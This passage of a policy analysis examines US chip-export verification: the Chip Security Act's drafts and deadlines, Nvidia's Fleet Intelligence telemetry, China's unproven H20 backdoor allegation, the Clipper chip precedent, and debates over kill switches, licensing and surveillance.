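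The bills that followed left out the second half. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act that month, and Foster joined Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and others on a House version. CSIS describes a requirement for "chip security mechanisms" on products under entries 3A090 and 4A090, which could include periodic check-ins with a server or software that authenticates the chip. Commerce would have 180 days to impose the requirement, and exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

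A redraft dated 15 July 2025, U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed more ways to comply:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certification by a company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, if it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server;
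- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

Only the ping needs the chip to do anything. An American cloud company with a data centre abroad could certify where its own chips are, and a customer with an isolated network could admit auditors. These options make the bill easier to comply with, but a periodic audit is the check that failed in Foster's Singapore story. Rehman (2026) makes this criticism in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, which discusses the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but quotes the text at length, and argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice because otherwise the owner can move the chips beforehand.

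The March version gave Commerce and the industry much more time. Commerce would have a year, instead of 180 days, both to require a mechanism and to issue the rule on reporting diversion and tampering. An assessment of stronger mechanisms, originally due after one year, would be due after two. Commerce would then have two more years to require them, but this step became optional because "shall" was changed to "may". If the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirement could arrive as late as December 2027, and any stronger ones as late as December 2030.

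For the first stage, the March text limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so it cannot hold chips back until something like a flexHEG is ready. The limit also gives companies grounds to object to any method that does not yet work well.

Supporters and critics disagree about who would choose the verification method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes the bill as letting companies decide how to verify their chips, with Commerce able to add secondary mechanisms. Rehman reads the bill as leaving the choice to Commerce. The passage Rehman quotes directs the Secretary to require "a chip security mechanism" without naming one, so much would depend on how Commerce wrote the rule. The choice matters considerably to chip owners because an inventory, an inspector's visit and a daily ping disclose different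 information.

Under another clause, the bill is not to be read as requiring mechanisms that "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). The wording quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund doesn't forbid manufacturers to build such mechanisms, though the Fund presents it as an explicit ban. It also doesn't limit what a location check may collect, because it concerns only whether the chip runs.

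The March text would allow a good deal of data collection. It would require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. Because a slow ping proves little, some reports would concern honest owners with bad connections. Section 6(c) would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. The record would amount to the central registry that flexHEG, as described in the original memo, was meant to make unnecessary.

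By November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip measures being considered for the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Inspections, company certifications and pings were all still acceptable ways of verifying a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

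On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the deal needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures in the defence bill. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 4 December, the bill's final text had not been published and the Act was not law.

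### "Potentially infeasible"

The industry's opposition began in July 2025 with a letter from the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association went further, calling the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

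Foster gave a different account in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, saying that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that they could implement the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. His account is weak evidence on its own because, as a cosponsor of the bill, he has an interest in showing that the safeguards are feasible.

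There is better evidence for at least the basic mechanism. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 that used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service as landmarks. AI Frontiers quotes Nvidia as acknowledging that it could feasibly develop a system to send "limited telemetry", including location. James Petrie, who has worked as a firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia.

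A narrower version of the association's objection still holds. Companies besides Nvidia make covered chips, and a working demonstration does not show that a system can resist owners who attack it. Changing a chip's architecture usually takes two to three years, so the original 180-day deadline was realistic only if firmware was enough. IAPS thought six months might be enough. The March text addresses much of this complaint by setting a one-year deadline and limiting the requirement to existing techniques. With those changes, it is hard to call the bill as a whole "infeasible", because a company could comply by counting its chips.

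Nvidia's position on chip smuggling has also shifted. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Faisal, he acknowledged at the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports all three measures, said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. Identifying the country requires less precision than identifying an address, and is roughly what a ping can do.

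### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional service, later named Fleet Intelligence, for operators of large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small program, or agent, that sends measurements from each machine to a website Nvidia hosts. The announcement was mainly about saving power, spotting overheating and finding faulty parts. Nvidia stressed that the agent can only read data, not change how a GPU operates, and that the company would publish the agent's source code.

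Reuters had reported that the software also times communication between a customer's systems and Nvidia's servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. This lets it estimate a GPU's location about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a less demanding method, in which customers sort their machines into "compute zones" such as a data centre, state or country, and a new machine shows as unassigned until someone places it. Locations entered by the owner are useful for maintenance but useless for catching smugglers, so the tool's value for export control depends on the timing measurements.

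Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free of charge. The release included remote attestation, with an Nvidia server checking the results daily or on request. Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, can send only ordinary measurements, even though the H100 itself supports attestation. Vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling Hopper chips, among others, in 2025.

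Compared with a signed ping, the service sends a great deal:

| | Signed ping | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which chip replied, and from what internet address | Each machine's name and its GPUs, with signed proof on newer chips |
| Location | A maximum distance from each server | An estimate from timing, by Reuters' account, and the customer's own labels |
| Activity | Only that the chip was on and reachable | Utilisation, power, temperature, memory and network use over time |
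| Software | Nothing | Versions of the operating system, drivers and other components |
| First recipient | Whoever runs the landmark servers | Nvidia |
| Storage | Depends on the rules for the scheme | 365 days by default, which the customer can change |

None of this includes model weights, training data or users' prompts, and Nvidia states that the agent collects only machine measurements and state. But if activity records show several thousand GPUs running near full power for two months and then going quiet, their operator has probably finished a large training run. Nvidia's (2026) list of software that the agent monitors also includes containers (packages in which operators run programs) and InfiniBand, a fast network for linking machines. Customers can see what the agent collects by reading its code and writing its output to local files, but they can't see what Nvidia does with the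 data it receives. Nvidia plans to gather anonymised fault data from all users to predict failures.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers, companies that rent out GPUs, outside the United States. It said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia therefore receives all the data the tool sends, while BIS would see whatever an audit calls for, which may be much less. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get data outside audits. A neocloud's tenants are in a weaker position than its operator, because the measurements reflect the tenants' work but the operator agrees to send them.

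Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, a number roughly comparable to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's estimate of chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Smugglers will also not install the agent. The requirement can still draw attention to a registered operator's chips when they stop reporting, so that someone can go and check. This would have been useful in Singapore if someone had acted within days of the reports stopping.

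The agent cannot stop a chip. Nvidia's leverage over operators is commercial, and the company had reportedly begun using it earlier in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia's later announcement did not give a start date, list the covered chips or set a penalty for refusing. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) asked Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, how his company would respond. Rudometkin worried about another hurdle for honest customers, but said that if promising to install the software helped them get approval for GPUs, "we're going to do it".

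## Backdoors, kill switches and central control: the dispute over Nvidia's H20

Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia a good deal of information about a customer's chips but no way to shut them down. In July 2025, months before Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, China's internet regulator alleged that outsiders might be able to track and shut down the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator never published evidence. Nvidia responded with a general argument against built-in controls, and the episode showed how a foreign buyer may react when American politicians propose them.

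### The summons and the missing evidence

Nvidia built the H20 to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China anyway in April 2025, then lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that Nvidia had been expecting to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China.

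The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting documents, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

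Neither ground is evidence about the H20. A company can know how to build a feature without putting it in a product, and Congress would have had little reason to propose location checks if Nvidia's chips already performed them. The US government's AI Action Plan, published the week before, did give some reason for suspicion, because it recommended using "new and existing location verification features". But an existing feature could be the signing key that a chip uses for remote attestation, rather than a hidden tracker.

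Chinese commentators differed in how certain they were that the chips had backdoors. The day after the summons, Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, discussed what would happen "if" the chips had backdoor risks, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, asserted that Nvidia chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a backdoor or a remote shutdown function in an H20. The American security researcher Bruce Schneier repeated the accusation without endorsing it in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

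The state newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. It is hard to see what proof would have satisfied the paper, because the maker of a sealed chip can't easily show that it has no backdoor. Even a chip without one accepts new firmware signed by Nvidia, which could add a backdoor later.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much worse. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, 51 days after the review opened, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products from their supply chains.

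Beijing could discourage buyers without a review. On 12 August, Bloomberg reported that China was urging companies to avoid the H20. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that H20 sales were only about $50 million in the latest quarter and that large orders had not materialised. She blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition.

The backdoor allegation was probably only part of the reason. Yuyuan Tantian had also complained that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). US officials had called the H20 outdated and said that selling it could limit the growth of Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei, which gave Chinese buyers more reasons to avoid it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a wider conflict between Washington's hope of keeping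 China dependent on American AI technology and Beijing's drive for self-reliance. A government seeking self-reliance has reason to promote doubts about a foreign chip whether or not it believes them.

### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons. The following week it published a longer answer in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes. In that answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company assured Beijing that no such controls existed and urged Washington not to require them.

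Nvidia argues that a function that disables GPUs could do great damage if misused, because medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars rely on them, and that nobody can reserve such a function for good purposes. In its view, a kill switch is a single point of failure, whereas sound security uses several layers of protection so that one flaw cannot bring down the whole system. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to remove them. Nvidia argues that a law requiring a kill switch would instead oblige companies to create a similar vulnerability.

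Nvidia also anticipates the comparison with phones that their owners can find or wipe remotely. It replies that those functions are "optional software features, controlled by the user", while a hardwired kill switch would be permanent and beyond the user's control. It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

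This is a good argument against a universal, secret off-switch, but most advocates of HEMs don't propose one. The bills in Congress cover high-end AI chips, so the examples of radar and scanners exaggerate the danger. The proposals are also public. Nvidia never discusses location checks in the post, although the Chip Security Act would require them. The point about a single point of failure applies much better to offline licensing, where a stolen or destroyed key could affect every chip in the scheme.

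Nvidia has so far kept its promise about kill switches, but it has largely given up the principle that monitoring should depend on the customer's consent. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU, but it will no longer be an "optional" feature for neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the new compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia now also supports writing the remote-access rules into law.

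### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way for investigators to listen. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it around a secret algorithm. It worked like this:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key. Two government agencies each stored half of a copy, an arrangement known as key escrow.
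2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation.
3. Each chip sent an extra block of data, the law enforcement access field. This contained the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, plus the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number for detecting errors or tampering).
4. The receiving chip verified the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
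5. Investigators with legal authority could read the serial number, obtain both halves of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, so a block of random data had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. His test device, which used the same escrow system, took about 38 milliseconds to check a block, so finding one that passed took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then use the NSA's encryption, but investigators who opened the access field would find only meaningless data.

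Nvidia warns of flaws that let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. The flaw Blaze found let a chip's own user escape the government's control, which is what a smuggler would want to do to an AI chip. It did not let criminals listen to other people's calls. The fear of outsiders came from the escrowed keys, because anyone who stole them could decrypt calls from a great many telephones. The episode therefore supports Rohlf's doubt that a HEM can withstand its owner at least as well as it supports Nvidia's warning about hackers.

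The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, rejects the comparison with Clipper for three reasons. A ping-based location check could arrive as a software update, while Clipper needed new hardware. The check could not read any data, while Clipper was designed to expose private conversations. Companies would run the checks openly, whereas Clipper was a classified government programme.

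The second difference settles the question of eavesdropping. The first is less reassuring than it sounds, because a function added in one update can be expanded in the next. The third depends on how Commerce would use its power to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Clipper is a closer parallel to offline licensing, since both rely on a few key holders whose keys affect every device. A leak of Clipper's keys would have exposed conversations, whereas the main danger of a licensing scheme is that someone with authority over the keys could stop the chips.

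CNAS, which supports HEMs, also uses Clipper as its example of a bad one. It cites the Secure Enclave, the security module in Apple's iPhones and MacBooks, as a good one because it helps ensure that the devices run only legitimate firmware and operating systems.

### Three designs and one word

The parties use "backdoor" in different senses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses it to mean hidden, undocumented access to a system. A broader definition also includes access that the owner knows about but cannot control. A "kill switch" is any function that lets someone other than the owner disable the chip.

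| Design | Does the owner know? | Can the owner refuse? | Can someone else stop the chip? | Is it a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location reply with an off setting | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mandatory operating licence | Yes | Only by giving up use of the chip | Yes, by withholding renewal | Only in the broader sense |
| Hidden remote command | No | No | Yes, if the command is a shutdown | Yes |

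Chinese state media accused Nvidia of building the hidden command into its chips. American lawmakers and think tanks have proposed versions of the other two. A mandatory licence is a kill switch even though nobody sends the chip a signal, and calling it a backdoor adds little except to suggest that it is secret.

The location reply is harder to classify once a law is involved. If owners could turn it off without consequences, smugglers would, and the check would be useless. Under the Chip Security Act's reporting rule, an owner who chose this check could still turn it off, but might then have to let in an inspector or explain to the Commerce Department why the chip stopped replying.

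The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks aren't backdoors by Nvidia's own definition, quoting the company as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The quotation omits the first word of Nvidia's sentence, "optional". The Fund is right that an open check under the owner's technical control isn't a backdoor in the Fund's sense, but Nvidia was writing about features that customers can decline.

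Security researchers have an older objection, which applies even when the means of access is not secret. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), written by fifteen researchers including Blaze and Schneier, opposed giving police special access to encrypted data. It argued that such access makes systems more complex, and so more likely to contain flaws, and that it creates concentrated targets for attackers. One of its examples was Greece, where in 2004 and 2005 intruders listened to the prime minister and about a hundred other people through the lawful wiretapping function in Vodafone's equipment, which the equipment's manufacturer had documented.

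The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that location checks would add no new hardware vulnerabilities because they would use attestation features that chips already have. That is a fair point about hardware, but the server and software that handle the requests are still new targets. The harm an attacker could do depends on what the channel can do. An intruder who took over a simple ping service might learn roughly where some chips are, or make a smuggled chip look legitimate. Someone who obtained a licensor's signing key could undermine the entire scheme, and someone who gained control of a remote shutdown command could turn off data centres.

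### Could chip checks replace wider surveillance?

The main civil-liberties argument for HEMs comes from a December 2024 CNAS paper. CNAS argues that as chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to reach any given dangerous capability, so export controls must cover more and more products. It adds that without those controls, preventing misuse of AI might require intrusive monitoring that would harm competitiveness and democratic values. CNAS proposes mechanisms in data-centre chips as a "third path" between blanket controls and mass monitoring. A chip could prove roughly where it is, or how much computation a training run used, without anyone inspecting the owner's code.

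The first premise also counts against the conclusion. If a dangerous capability needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, it will need only about 3,100 after five years. A scheme that monitors only the largest clusters would then miss it, and would have to cover many more owners to keep up. CNAS can still argue that checking chips is less intrusive than reading everyone's prompts and training data, but the claim that the checks will stay narrow is much weaker.

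It is also uncertain whether chip checks would replace other controls. CNAS recommended that Commerce define a set of security and governance features and promise not to apply new export restrictions to chips that have them. Under such a promise, a chip check would replace a broader control. So far, the checks have mostly been added to other measures. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued rules against Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres (Wright, 2026, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China’s Remote Access to American AI Chips*). Nvidia is requiring Fleet Intelligence while it continues to check customers' sites after delivery, according to Stanciuc.

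### Wider powers and pressure on key holders

Critics often warn of function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes it wasn't built for. There is already some evidence of this with AI chips. The Chip Security Act states that it does not require a kill switch, but Representative Foster, one of its cosponsors, plans a stricter bill for 2027. That bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip could not connect until the licence is verified, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for some customers in less than a year. CNAS even considers adjustability an advantage of its version of a limit on cluster size, since exporters could change the technical settings as AI development changes.

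Supporters can reply that Foster is proposing his licence in public and Congress can reject it. Expansion isn't inevitable either, as the government abandoned Clipper after a public backlash. But once every exported chip has to identify itself to a server, a licensing law would need much less new engineering.

A separate danger is that a government could coerce the key holders, which would require no new law and perhaps no public debate. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write special software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI could not write the software itself because the phone accepted only code signed by Apple. Apple refused, with support in court from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the government withdrew after finding another way into the phone. No higher court settled whether the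 government could compel a company to sign such code.

The phone was an iPhone 5c, which has no Secure Enclave, but the case shows how a government can put pressure on whoever holds a signing key. Nvidia could face the same pressure because it signs the firmware for its chips and is subject to American law. Beijing could fairly point out that this danger exists without any HEM. A HEM with a built-in function for reporting or shutdown would increase the danger, since officials would only have to ask the company to use it. Requiring signatures from several countries would help against pressure from one government, but it would also introduce the vetoes that complicate flexHEG.

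### Dependence on Washington

China's Ministry of State Security warned on 21 July 2025, ten days before the summons, that foreign manufacturers might control devices remotely through backdoors. It suggested that people in sensitive positions use Chinese chips and operating systems, according to Geopolitechs. After the summons, Chinese commentators predicted in Asia Times that other American chips would face similar investigations. Nvidia also warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

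The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let Washington approve more chip sales to countries it trusts. Without them, it says, officials who cannot tell where chips go will block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common, and buyers there will turn to Chinese suppliers. This argument is persuasive for a cloud company in Malaysia that wants American chips and has nothing to hide, but China would gain nothing, because the checks are meant to exclude it.

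Washington already has considerable power over Chinese buyers without a kill switch. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. It later agreed to consider exports of the more powerful H200 case by case, in return for a 25% fee, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Congressional leaders have agreed to include a measure in the 2026 defence bill that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. A sales ban forces buyers to postpone expansion but leaves their installed chips running, whereas expired operating licences would shut down the data centres they already have.

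### Private chips that someone else can stop

Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The dealer could apply the brake without knowing where the customer drives, and an offline licence similarly works without revealing what the chip is doing. A company could keep its models and data secret and still lose all its computing power when its licences ran out. Better encryption would not prevent this, because the licensor uses no information from inside the chips.

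CNAS describes licensing as a way to control access that is "consistent and predictable to the end user". But the owner can count on access only until the next renewal, unless the law limits the grounds for refusal and provides a quick appeal. If an appeal took six months, an owner with a 30-day licence could win and still have spent five months without working chips. A rule that licences continue during an appeal would prevent this, but it would also give a smuggler six more months of computing.
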